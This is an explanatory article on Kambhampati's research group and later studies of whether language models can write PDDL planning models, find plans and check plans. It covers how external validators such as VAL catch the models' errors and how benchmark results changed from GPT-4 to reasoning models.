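# Kambhampati's group on why planning models written by language models need external critics

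## Planning models, planners and plan validators

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University argues that large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot make or check plans by themselves. The group says they can still draft a formal description of a planning problem and propose candidate plans, as long as something outside the model checks both. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) presents this argument at length. The group's regular contributors are Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam, Lin Guan and Kaya Stechly, all at Arizona State, and Sarath Sreedharan, who has since moved to Colorado State University.

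The group's main experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and language models have improved much since. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that the best models now solve about as many planning tasks as the best specialised programs. How much of the group's argument still holds depends on distinctions from automated planning, a field several decades older than language models.

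### States, actions and PDDL

Classical planning is the simplest version of the planning problem. Every action has one known outcome, and the planner knows the whole starting situation. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition, in which a classical planning problem consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal.

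A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, such as "block A is on the table". Anything missing from the list counts as false. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Add effects are facts that become true and delete effects are facts that become false. If *s* is the current state, an action is available only when *s* contains all of its preconditions, and taking it leads to the state

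*s′* = (*s* \ delete effects) ∪ add effects.

Applying an action removes some facts from the state and adds others. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is available when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

Researchers write all this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. McDermott, Ghallab and colleagues (1998, *PDDL*) created it for a planning competition, to express the "physics" of a domain. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the predicates (templates for facts, such as "x is on y"), object types and actions. The problem file names the objects and gives the initial state and the goal. One domain file can serve thousands of problem files, so a mistake in it can spoil thousands of plans. "Domain model" here means the content of the domain file.

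This is one action from Blocksworld, a toy domain with a table, some blocks and a robot arm that can hold one block at a time:

```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (holding ?x)
  :effect (and (ontable ?x) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x))))
```

The symbol `?x` stands for any block. The arm can put a block down only if it is holding that block. Afterwards the block is on the table and clear (no other block sits on it), and the hand is empty. The line with `not` is the delete effect, which removes the fact that the arm is holding the block.

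Blocksworld has three more actions. To pick up a block from the table, the arm must be empty and the block must be clear. To stack one block on another, the arm must be holding the first block and the second must be clear. To unstack a block from the one beneath it, the arm must be empty and the block being removed must be clear.

### Running a plan, then breaking it

*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025), a paper on training language models with feedback from a plan checker, gives an example in which blocks A, B and C start on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and four actions are enough to build it.

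| Action | Facts that hold afterwards |
|---|---|
| (initial state) | A, B and C on the table; all three clear; hand empty |
| pick up B | A and C on the table; A and C clear; holding B |
| stack B on C | A and C on the table; B on C; A and B clear; hand empty |
| pick up A | C on the table; B on C; B clear; holding A |
| stack A on B | C on the table; B on C; A on B; A clear; hand empty |

The order of the actions matters. Elsewhere in its training prompts, *Teaching LLMs to Plan* gives a different "correct sequence" for the same problem: pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C. This sequence follows the order in which the problem file lists the two goals, but it fails at the third action because A is already on B, and the arm can only pick up a clear block. That an invalid plan with only three blocks and four actions was published is a decent practical argument for having a program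 check plans.

The usual plan validator is VAL, which was first developed to support an international planning competition whose entrants produced several thousand plans (Howey, Long and Fox 2004, *VAL*). VAL takes a domain file, a problem file and a plan. Starting from the initial state, it checks that each action's preconditions hold and applies the action's effects before moving to the next one. After the last action, it compares the resulting state with the goal. This automates the bookkeeping in the table above and involves no search.

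If we delete the third action from the good plan, the arm tries to stack A on B without having picked A up. VAL lists the facts that the first two actions add and delete, then prints "Plan failed because of unsatisfied precondition in: (stack a b)". With repair advice switched on, it also prints "Set (holding a) to true".

That advice identifies the missing fact, but as Howey and colleagues point out, it does not indicate which action would supply the fact or what else in the plan that action might disrupt. The remedy is obvious here, but they note that in the worst case, working out a repair is as hard as planning.

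Kambhampati's group sends reports of plan errors to language models in plain English. One example in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the failing action, "pick up the red block", and the unmet precondition, "the red block is clear".

### What soundness guarantees

A planner or checker is sound if it never returns or approves a plan that is invalid in its domain model. A planner is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A planner can have one property without the other. For example, a program that always answered "no plan found" would be sound but not complete.

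Soundness is easy to add to a language model from outside. If VAL checks every plan from any source and the failures are discarded, the remaining plans are all valid in the planning model, however poor the source is. Corrêa and colleagues treat the language models in their tests this way, and the group's own framework, LLM-Modulo, relies on the same principle. This filtering can't guarantee completeness, because a checker can only approve plans that have been proposed.

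Even a complete conventional planner is guaranteed to find a plan, if one exists, only when given unlimited time and memory. In Blocksworld, three blocks and an arm can be in 22 different states, and ten blocks can be in about 105 million. Corrêa and colleagues set Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. With half an hour and 8 GiB of memory for each task, the best of their three classical planners solved 234 of 360 tasks across eight domains.

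Soundness guarantees less than the word suggests, because it is relative to the domain model. Suppose the Blocksworld file omits the pick-up action's precondition that the block be clear. In the bad plan from the training prompt, the arm picks up A and stacks it on B. It then picks up B, which the faulty model permits, and stacks B on C. The final state contains "A on B" and "B on C", which satisfies the goal, so VAL passes the plan. VAL's result is correct because the plan is valid in that model, but on a real table the arm would be reaching for a block with another one on top of it.

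GPT-4 left out much the same condition in practice when Guan and colleagues asked it to describe how a household robot picks things up.

Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025) observe in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* that an incorrect model may produce plans that do not work in the real world, or may rule out plans that would. Even one unnecessary precondition can rule out a working plan, and this kind of error is probably harder to notice because the user sees only that the planner found no plan.

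VAL's soundness also depends on how its developers interpreted PDDL, and Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warn that the speed optimisations in VAL's code make it hard to confirm that the code matches the language's intended meaning. This is a minor concern for simple domains like Blocksworld. Howey and colleagues describe the core of PDDL as having few ambiguities, and the difficult cases involve extensions such as actions that take time or quantities that change continuously.

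### Syntax errors and factual errors

The forgotten precondition is a factual error: well-formed PDDL that misdescribes the world. A syntax error breaks the rules of PDDL itself. GPT-4 made one of each in a single action, inflating a wheel, which Guan and colleagues reproduce in their appendix. Slightly shortened, its first attempt at the preconditions was

`:precondition (and (robot-holding ?w) (wheel-deflated ?w) (wheel-intact ?w))`

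There is nothing wrong with the grammar. But the robot could inflate a wheel without a pump, and it took a person to point that out. GPT-4 then added a pump to the action's parameters, in effect writing

`:parameters (?w - wheel ?p - pump)`

This line is invalid because the domain has no object type called `pump`. The group counts this as a syntax error, though programmers might call it a type error. An automatic check caught it, and GPT-4 replaced `pump` with `small_object`, which is a type in the domain.

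A file that passes such checks may still be wrong. Linköping University's *Troubleshooting* (2023), a help page for students on a planning course, shows VAL's parser finding three errors in one domain file. The parser finds none in another domain file and its problem file, but the page adds that "there might still be something wrong". It also describes a typo that VAL's parser does not detect. In PDDL, `crate7 - crate` declares one object, a crate named `crate7`. Without the space after the hyphen, `crate7 -crate` declares two objects, `crate7` and `-crate`. Some planners read the mistyped line as two objects, while others read it as one crate.

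Bercher and colleagues describe how developed a planning model is with a scale taken from work of the 1990s. An "initial" model still contains syntax errors. A "compilable" model parses but does not capture everything the actions do. A "runnable" model can solve at least some problems from the domain, and a "proven" one meets the needs of its application. A parser can tell an initial model from a compilable one, but judging the later stages requires evidence about the world, perhaps from a person who knows the setting or from a plan that passed every check and then failed when a robot tried it.

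### Three jobs for a language model

Writing the domain model, finding a plan and checking a plan are separate tasks, and a language model that does one well may do another badly. Much of the disagreement about whether language models "can plan" comes from treating these tasks as one.

Finding a plan means producing a sequence of actions that works for a given domain model and problem. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish this from having general knowledge about planning. They argue that someone who wants a wedding plan may be satisfied with sensible general advice and may mistake it for an executable plan, in which every conflict between steps has been resolved. In their view, many early claims about language models' planning abilities rested on confusing the two. PDDL tasks leave less room for this confusion because a plan is correct only if executing it reaches the goal.

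Checking a plan takes the same two files plus a candidate plan, and should produce a verdict and preferably a reason. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), the group's test suite, treats finding and checking plans as separate tasks. Where a PDDL model exists, VAL can already check plans with little compute, so a language model's verdicts matter most where nobody has written a formal model.

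There is no equivalent of VAL for checking domain models. A parser can find syntax errors, but in experiments by Guan and colleagues, catching factual errors fell mainly to people. Guan and colleagues also warn that a person might accidentally certify an incorrect model, and every sound planner and checker used afterward would then rely on that model.

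## Whether language models can find and check plans by themselves

Kambhampati's group began testing language models on planning problems in the summer of 2022. The models of that time were bad at finding plans, and in 2023 the group reported that GPT-4 was bad at checking them too. The group's conclusion about finding plans no longer holds for newer models. There is less evidence about checking, and it is more mixed.

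### How PlanBench sets and marks its problems

Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench around two domains, Blocksworld and Logistics, in which trucks and planes carry packages between cities. It has eight kinds of task. In two, the model has to find a plan, either any valid one or an optimal one. In the others, it has to check a plan, predict the result of executing one, recognise a reworded goal, reuse an old plan, replan after an unexpected change, or generalise from example plans. Most of the group's published scores are for finding any valid plan on a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks.

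A generator writes random problems in PDDL, and a program turns them into English using a sentence template for each fact and action. The language model lists its plan one action per line, a parser converts the lines back into PDDL, and VAL automatically checks the plan. If the parser can't extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong.

PlanBench can count a plan as a success even if it includes unnecessary actions. In one published example, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 cleared the orange block, then unnecessarily moved the red block to the table before stacking orange on it. The plan passed, though it used six actions when four would have been enough.

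Blocksworld is common in the planning literature, so a model may have seen many solved examples in its training data. PlanBench therefore includes obfuscated versions of its domains. One of these, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of actions and facts with misleading words or random strings but keeps the logic the same. A classical planner treats names as arbitrary labels, so both versions are equally easy for it to solve.

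### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid on average. With a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the Blocksworld problems and 14% of the Logistics problems. On Mystery Blocksworld, an obfuscated version of Blocksworld, it solved 4.3% of the problems disguised with misleading words and 2% of those disguised with random strings. The 12% average appears to include the obfuscated problems, because GPT-4 scored higher than that on both plain domains.

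Asking GPT-4 to write out the state before each action raised its Blocksworld score only to 35.6%, though it doubled the score on the misleading-word version to 9%. The group also trained the older GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with solutions, after which it solved 122 of the 600 test problems, up from six without the training. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that such training made no major difference, which seems a little harsh given that improvement.

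By 2024, newer models were doing much better on plain Blocksworld but no better on the obfuscated version. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of the plain problems without a worked example and none of the 600 obfuscated ones. The best model on the plain problems, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them and 0.8% of the obfuscated ones.

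### The argument that models retrieve plans

The group's explanation was that language models do "approximate retrieval". They rebuild an answer word by word from patterns in their training text, without working it out. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, and the group's position paper of the same year give the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. A language model spends the same amount of computation on each word, however hard the question is. Planning needs search, and harder problems need more of it, so a model that answers straight away can't be searching.
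2. A model trained on much of the web can still get plans right by recalling similar ones. A correct plan is therefore weak evidence of planning.
3. Renaming everything makes recall harder and leaves the planning problem unchanged.
4. Models that solved a fair share of the plain problems solved almost none of the renamed ones.
5. Their correct plans therefore came mostly from recall.

Kambhampati compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested reasoning the first time someone asked it, but now it mostly shows whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

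The claim about renaming is the weak point, because someone who plans well may still rely on the meanings of words to keep track of what is where, and would presumably do worse if "stack" became a random string. The group has a good answer to this objection in a further test, where Valmeekam and colleagues included a key in the prompt for translating the obfuscated names back into ordinary Blocksworld. GPT-4 was good at translation, so it should have been able to translate the problem and then do about as well as on the plain version, but it scored only 10%.

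The argument is less convincing as a claim about language models in general, because a model that writes thousands of words of working before it answers spends more computation on harder problems. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that prompting or training a model to show its steps changes the nature of the original prompt or training. That may be true, but a model trained differently might still be able to plan.

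### GPT-4 as its own critic

Kambhampati's group doubted that GPT-4 could make up for its unreliable planning by spotting its bad plans and trying again. Although checking an answer takes far less computation than finding one for many problems, the group thought a language model was unlikely to benefit from this, because a system that retrieves its answers would also retrieve its judgments about them.

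Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested whether GPT-4 could find and check plans by itself on 100 Blocksworld problems. One copy of GPT-4 proposed a plan, and another judged it and explained any errors. The explanation went into the next prompt, and the loop ran until the judge approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single try and 55 with self-critique. It solved 88 when VAL, an external plan validator, was the judge.

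GPT-4 was far too lenient as a judge. VAL found that 45 of the 100 final plans were invalid, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of those 45. It had also approved 54 of the 55 valid plans, so only 59% of the plans it approved were valid.

The result was worse for graph colouring, the task of colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Checking an answer means looking at each connection once. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 small networks. It coloured 16 correctly in a single try, but only one when it critiqued its own answers.

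Here the judge was too strict. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some stage in 40 of the 100 runs, but the judge accepted none of them. In 39 of those runs, it rejected the correct colouring by citing connections that did not exist. In the other run, the correct colouring was kept only because the rounds had run out. In a separate test, GPT-4 accepted two of 100 correct colourings.

This explains why self-critique lowered one score and not the other. A model whose first answer is correct loses it only if the judge rejects it. GPT-4 rarely rejected a valid plan, so self-critique did little harm in Blocksworld, and the extra attempts may account for much of the gain. Kambhampati later cited both studies when he wrote that performance "actually worsens" with self-verification, but for plans this is true only in comparison with using VAL.

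The group also varied the amount of detail in an external checker's feedback to the model. In graph colouring, this made almost no difference. GPT-4 got about 40% right whether the feedback was only that the answer was wrong, identified one conflict or listed them all. Taking 15 separate answers without any criticism and picking out any correct one also gave 40%. The benefit came from having more attempts and a checker that could identify a correct answer.

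It is less clear whether detailed feedback helps with plans. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when VAL reported only whether a plan was valid, and 43 when it described either the first error or all of them. Valmeekam and colleagues call the effect minimal. The six-problem difference could be chance, but 50 problems are too few to show that detail doesn't matter. In a 2024 follow-up that added an arithmetic puzzle called Game of 24, Stechly and colleagues found that repeating the original prompt until a sound checker accepted the answer kept most of the gains.

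### Better instructions for checking

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) got a very different result from a model of the same era in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They told Gemini 1.5 Pro to go through its plan one action at a time, look up the preconditions, check that they held and write down the resulting state. VAL follows the same procedure, but the model carried it out in text. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, the score rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict. Using VAL for feedback gave a barely better score of 91.5%.

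They then removed parts of the instructions in stages, using problems with up to seven blocks. First attempts scored about 56% at every stage. Self-critique raised this to 79.5% with the full instructions, 74.4% without the domain definition, 64% when the step-by-step procedure was also removed, and 57.5% with only a request to evaluate the plan. Almost all of the gain depended on making the model trace through the plan. GPT-4's judge in the 2023 study had a description of the domain but could reply in any form, so some of its failure was probably due to the prompt.

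Most of the remaining mistakes were still approvals of bad plans, the dangerous kind of mistake. On Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique raised Gemini's score from 22.3% to 37.8%. Feedback from VAL did no better, at 37.3%, because the main difficulty there was finding a valid plan.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a possible reason why models' ability to check plans might improve before their other planning skills. They gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters eight kinds of planning question. Larger models and longer reasoning helped with questions about single steps, such as which actions are available, and with validating whole plans, which involves checking a series of single steps. Neither helped much with questions about which situations are reachable or which facts every successful plan must make true along the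 way. The largest commercial models may not share this weakness.

### OpenAI's o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning, hidden from the user, before it answers. The group had results within about a week. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the obfuscated ones, on which GPT-4 had reached only 10% with the translation key. In case the published obfuscation had leaked into the training data, they made a new one from random strings, and o1-preview still solved 37.3%. In a longer version of the study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), o1-preview solved 94% of Logistics problems and 52% of an obfuscated set. The group began to call o1 an "approximate reasoner", more or less abandoning the retrieval explanation for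 models of this kind.

o1-preview still solved only 23.6% of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed plans of at least 20 steps. It seemed to have a cap on the length of its reasoning, which may have lowered the score. The group also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. The model correctly identified 27 as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. On the random-string version, it also labelled 11.5% of solvable problems impossible.

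o1-preview also cost more than GPT-4, at $42.12 per hundred problems compared with $1.80. Fast Downward, a classical planner running on a personal computer, solved every problem in the 600-problem sets in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost.

A few months later, reasoning models still did much worse than the classical planner Fast Downward on a wider range of domains. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, tested nine models on 93 problems from five domains. The best two, the full o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, each solved 63.4% of the problems, while Fast Downward solved all but two.

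### The result that overturned the planning claim

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test than PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems, which have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Their test had 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight competition domains, and a classical planner's solutions to some of them had more than 1,000 steps. Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no access to tools. VAL then checked whether each plan was valid.

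| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Original names | Obfuscated names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, so they are demanding baselines. The results in this table are strong evidence that language models can find plans.

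Relative performance varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches to children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, where several vehicles must divide up the exploration of a planet, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Someone who knew in advance which of the three classical planners suited each domain could have solved 253 tasks, slightly more than Gemini's total.

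Gemini sometimes recognised the domains in the obfuscated column, which could have affected its score there. Its reasoning traces show it identifying four of the eight from their structure alone: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. It might, for example, work out that a grid with things to push around was Sokoban, a puzzle game. It never identified the other four. The net loss was seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition had been raising its score, the score should have fallen further in the domains it didn't recognise.

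This weakens obfuscation as a test, though. The retrieval argument depended on new names cutting a model off from what it had memorised, but a model that can recognise Sokoban without any of its words can still use some of what it memorised. Gemini's success on obfuscated tests is therefore weaker evidence that it plans than GPT-4's failure was that it didn't, which was fairly good evidence. Gemini's results on the four domains it didn't recognise are more persuasive than its overall total.

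Gemini also used more reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of one) when problems lacked familiar names, and on some tasks it hit its limit of 65,536. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in QwQ-32B, a much smaller open model, which typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld problem.

Classical planners still need far less computing power. They ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the planners use orders of magnitude less energy and time. If a problem is already written in PDDL, it usually makes sense to try a classical planner first.

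A classical planner such as LAMA would be the wrong choice for some problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks that involved digging blocks out of many towers and stacking them in order. LAMA ran into trouble at about 25 target blocks, while Gemini solved some tasks with more than 100. When the researchers recast the towers as an abstract graph, Gemini began to fail intermittently at around 90 target blocks and consistently after 150.

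The tasks suited a step-by-step approach, because each tower held at most one target block and could be cleared separately. Bohnet and colleagues describe Gemini's plans as matching the shortest possible length almost perfectly, but they report that Gemini solved about 58% of these tasks and only 21% optimally. With two target blocks in each tower, it solved about as many tasks but only 10% optimally.

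### What the models were given

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks in the test by Corrêa and colleagues. A sound classical planner returns no plan when it fails, but a language model may return several hundred plausible actions with a mistake somewhere in the middle, so the user needs a validator such as VAL to tell that plan from a good one. Corrêa and colleagues did not ask the models to check plans, so their results provide little evidence about whether the models could do this themselves.

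The models were also given a correct PDDL domain file that already contained every precondition and effect. The results therefore measure how well the models plan from a correct description of the world, not whether they could write one.

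## How GPT-4 wrote planning models and what it got wrong

Someone with expertise in PDDL usually has to write a correct domain file by hand. In May 2023, Guan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could do most of the writing. They expected it to be better at this than at planning, because its training data, drawn from much of the web, contains a great deal about what everyday actions require and change.

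Kambhampati's group used three domains. Logistics and Tyreworld, which involves changing car wheels, come from planning competitions. The third, Household, describes a one-armed robot with 22 skills, such as opening drawers and vacuuming carpets.

### One action at a time

GPT-4 wrote the PDDL for each action separately. Each prompt began with instructions and two worked examples from Blocksworld. It then described the domain (the household robot has one gripper, so it can hold only one object) and the action, and listed the predicates that GPT-4 had defined so far. GPT-4 replied with the action's parameters, preconditions and effects. If it needed a new predicate, it also had to explain in English what the predicate meant.

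The predicate list started empty and grew with each action. The list helped keep the actions consistent with each other. If one action made `(closed ?x)` true and another required `(shut ?x)`, a planner would treat these as unrelated facts.

After GPT-4 had described the last action, the researchers repeated the process with the full list of predicates. On the first pass, GPT-4's description of picking something up might not account for furniture with doors. By the second pass, the list included a predicate from the action for opening furniture, which could prompt GPT-4 to include that detail.

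Guan and colleagues acknowledge that writing the whole domain at once might have given GPT-4 a better overall view. But language models in 2023 could handle only limited amounts of text, and the researchers needed to leave room for corrections in the same conversation.

### Counting the errors

Graduate students who knew PDDL then corrected GPT-4's planning models. Each correction counted as one error, whether it added a missing precondition, removed an irrelevant one or replaced a wrong predicate.

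| Domain | Actions | Parameters, preconditions and effects | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | 218+ |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | 94+ |

GPT-4 made 59 errors in 41 actions, while GPT-3.5 made at least 350, with output too messy for an exact count. Some of GPT-4's errors were minor. For example, it sometimes added a redundant but harmless requirement that the robot be able to pick up an object it was already holding.

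Only three of the 59 errors were syntax errors, and the other 56 were factual. The syntax figure is a little low because simple scripts caught the easiest syntax errors, such as the undefined `pump` type, and sent them back to GPT-4 before the count.

GPT-4 made about one error for every five parameters, preconditions and effects combined in Household, and one for every 27 in each of the two competition domains. Household has more physical constraints, which probably explains some of the difference. GPT-4 may also have seen PDDL files for the competition domains during training.

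### Too strict and too permissive

GPT-4's action for heating food in a microwave included these three preconditions, where `?x` is the food, `?y` is the microwave and `?z` is a dish:

```
(object-on ?x ?y)
(object-in ?x ?z)
(object-on ?z ?y)
```

In this domain, `object-on` means that something is directly on or in a piece of furniture or an appliance. The second and third lines correctly require the food to be in the dish and the dish to be in the microwave. The first line is wrong because it also requires the food to be directly in the microwave. When the robot puts food in a dish, the food stops being directly on the furniture, and the robot would have to take it out of the dish to change that. Unless the initial state happens to list both facts, no sequence of actions can make them true together. The domain model is so strict that a planner would find no plan for making a hot pizza.

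The same action is also too permissive, because GPT-4 left out the requirement that `?y` be a microwave. If someone fixed only the first error, the robot could heat a pizza by putting it in the fridge and closing the door.

GPT-4's action for picking things up has a more dangerous gap. GPT-4 included the prompt's condition that the object not be on top of another one, but left out the condition that nothing be on top of the object, even though it had a suitable predicate from the action for stacking things. As with the faulty Blocksworld file, VAL would accept a plan that pulls one lunch box out from under another.

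A syntax check catches neither error, because both actions use predicates from the domain's list with the right number and types of arguments.

Guan and colleagues suggest using plans to find such errors. If the planner finds no plan, the user can write one that ought to work and run it through a validator such as VAL. For the pizza, VAL would stop at the heating step and report that the food was not directly in the microwave. If the planner finds a plan that the user rejects or the robot can't carry out, one of the actions in it probably lacks a precondition or an effect.

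### Corrections in plain English

Users did not need to read PDDL to correct it. GPT-4 had explained every predicate in English, so the researchers could have each action translated into ordinary sentences. A user could reply with a correction such as "the item is no longer pickupable after being mashed". The researchers replayed the conversation in which GPT-4 had written the action and added the correction as the next message.

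GPT-4 fixed all 56 factual errors in 59 messages. The user had to repeat one correction, and two of GPT-4's fixes introduced new errors. GPT-3.5 did not fix all 56 and sometimes introduced new errors.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could follow corrections, but much weaker evidence that the method works for people who don't know PDDL, because experts had already found the errors. An ordinary user might easily read the description of the pick-up action without noticing what was missing.

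### Planning with the corrected models

The researchers then set 27 Household tasks and 21 Logistics tasks. They supplied the initial states, and GPT-4 translated each instruction into a PDDL goal.

| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with up to eight rounds of feedback from VAL | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward | 95% | 100% |

All three methods used the corrected domain models, which GPT-4 received in plain English. Fast Downward failed only when GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal. GPT-4's domain models were therefore good enough to plan with after experts had fixed them. No comparable figure exists for the uncorrected versions with 59 errors, which a user without an expert would have had.

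VAL's feedback helped GPT-4 a lot, but GPT-4 often got stuck and proposed the same plan again.

GPT-4 had one advantage over the Fast Downward planner. Some of the Household instructions specified an order that the predicates could not express. GPT-4's plans always followed that order, even when they were invalid for other reasons. Fast Downward's plans were valid but occasionally odd. For example, one put an unused knife on a toaster, because nothing in the domain model ruled that out.

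### Scoring a domain model by its plans

Correcting PDDL by hand is slow, and two correct domain models can look quite different. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, used an automatic score that compares a generated domain model with a trusted reference model. A planner produces a set of plans from each one, and VAL checks each set in the other model. For a single problem, the score is

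½ × (share of reference plans valid in the generated model + share of generated plans valid in the reference model).

If the generated model produces no plans at all, the second share counts as zero.

Suppose the planner finds ten plans from the reference model for a household problem. If the generated model's only error is the missing pick-up condition, all ten plans will pass in the generated model, because removing a precondition of this kind can't invalidate a plan. Suppose the planner also finds ten plans from the generated model, and four of them pull an object out from under another. Only the other six pass in the reference model, so the score is ½ × (10/10 + 6/10) = 80%.

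With the microwave error, a problem that requires hot food scores ½ × (0/10 + 0) = 0%, because none of the reference plans pass and the planner finds no plans using the generated model. The error does not affect problems without heating.

A low first share suggests that the domain model is too strict, and a low second share suggests that it is too permissive. The overall score is the average over several problems. Oswald and colleagues used five per domain, which might not expose every error, so a perfect score is strong evidence that the model is correct but not proof.

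One study tested language models on eight domains, several of them newly designed so that the models could not have seen them. Over 160 runs, 20 per domain, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini averaged 54% without feedback and produced 17 perfect domain models. Feedback raised the average to as much as 72% and the number of perfect models to at most 35.

The feedback took two forms. In one, VAL ran plans known to work and reported where they failed in the generated model, which is a good way to find conditions that are too strict. The other used landmarks, which here are sets of actions, at least one of which must appear in every valid plan. If the generated model allows a plan with none of a landmark's actions, the model is probably too permissive.

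Both forms of feedback came from the reference model, which a real user wouldn't have. A user could supply some working plans instead, but that may work less well than these results suggest. But gpt-5-mini is a small model, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. Size isn't the only factor, though, since the even smaller gpt-5-nano averaged only 46% without feedback but produced 30 perfect models, and up to 46 with feedback.

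On a checkers domain, gpt-5-nano averaged 50% with almost no variation between runs when it used both kinds of feedback and a search over possible revisions. A domain model would get this score if it accepted every good plan but all the plans generated from it were bad. This is probably what happened, because the search stopped as soon as the known good plans passed, even if the model also allowed bad ones.

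### Newer systems for writing and repairing PDDL

Better tools have largely solved the syntax problem for capable models. In *Agent2World*, Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1-mini to write domain models from descriptions of 103 domains. Working alone, it produced valid PDDL 45.5% of the time. This rose to 93.1% when several copies worked together, searching the web, writing tests and trying out the results.

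The content improved less. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the reference file, the score for preconditions rose from 33.9 to 63.7. Invalid files appear to count as zero, so much of that gain may come from the better syntax. Two files can express the same rule with different predicates, so a mismatch isn't always an error, but at 63.7 the files could still contain many factual errors.

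Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) used a more direct test in *PDDLCoder*. Their system writes both the domain file and the problem file, using a parser and a planner to check its work. It receives the action names but not their preconditions or effects. A simulator that the system can't access then runs the final plan. With DeepSeek v4 Flash as the language model, the plan worked for 95 of 106 problems. With the same language model, the best earlier method for writing PDDL solved 48. The language model solved 79 when asked to plan directly.

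Of PDDLCoder's 11 failures, two ended without a plan and nine produced a plan that failed in the simulator. This imbalance makes sense because a system that assumes the task is solvable can treat a failure to find a plan as a sign that the PDDL is too strict, but has no similar sign when the PDDL is too permissive.

To catch bad plans, PDDLCoder has a language model compare each plan with the original description. Without this reviewer, the number of failing plans rose from nine to 28. Most of the additional failures were in a new domain in which a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs, where the success rate fell from 93.3% to 40%. A frequent mistake was to let the arm take a ring from underneath another one, which is essentially GPT-4's pick-up error. Yet DeepSeek solved 96.7% of these problems when it planned directly, so it could follow the rule while planning but often failed to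 write it into the PDDL.

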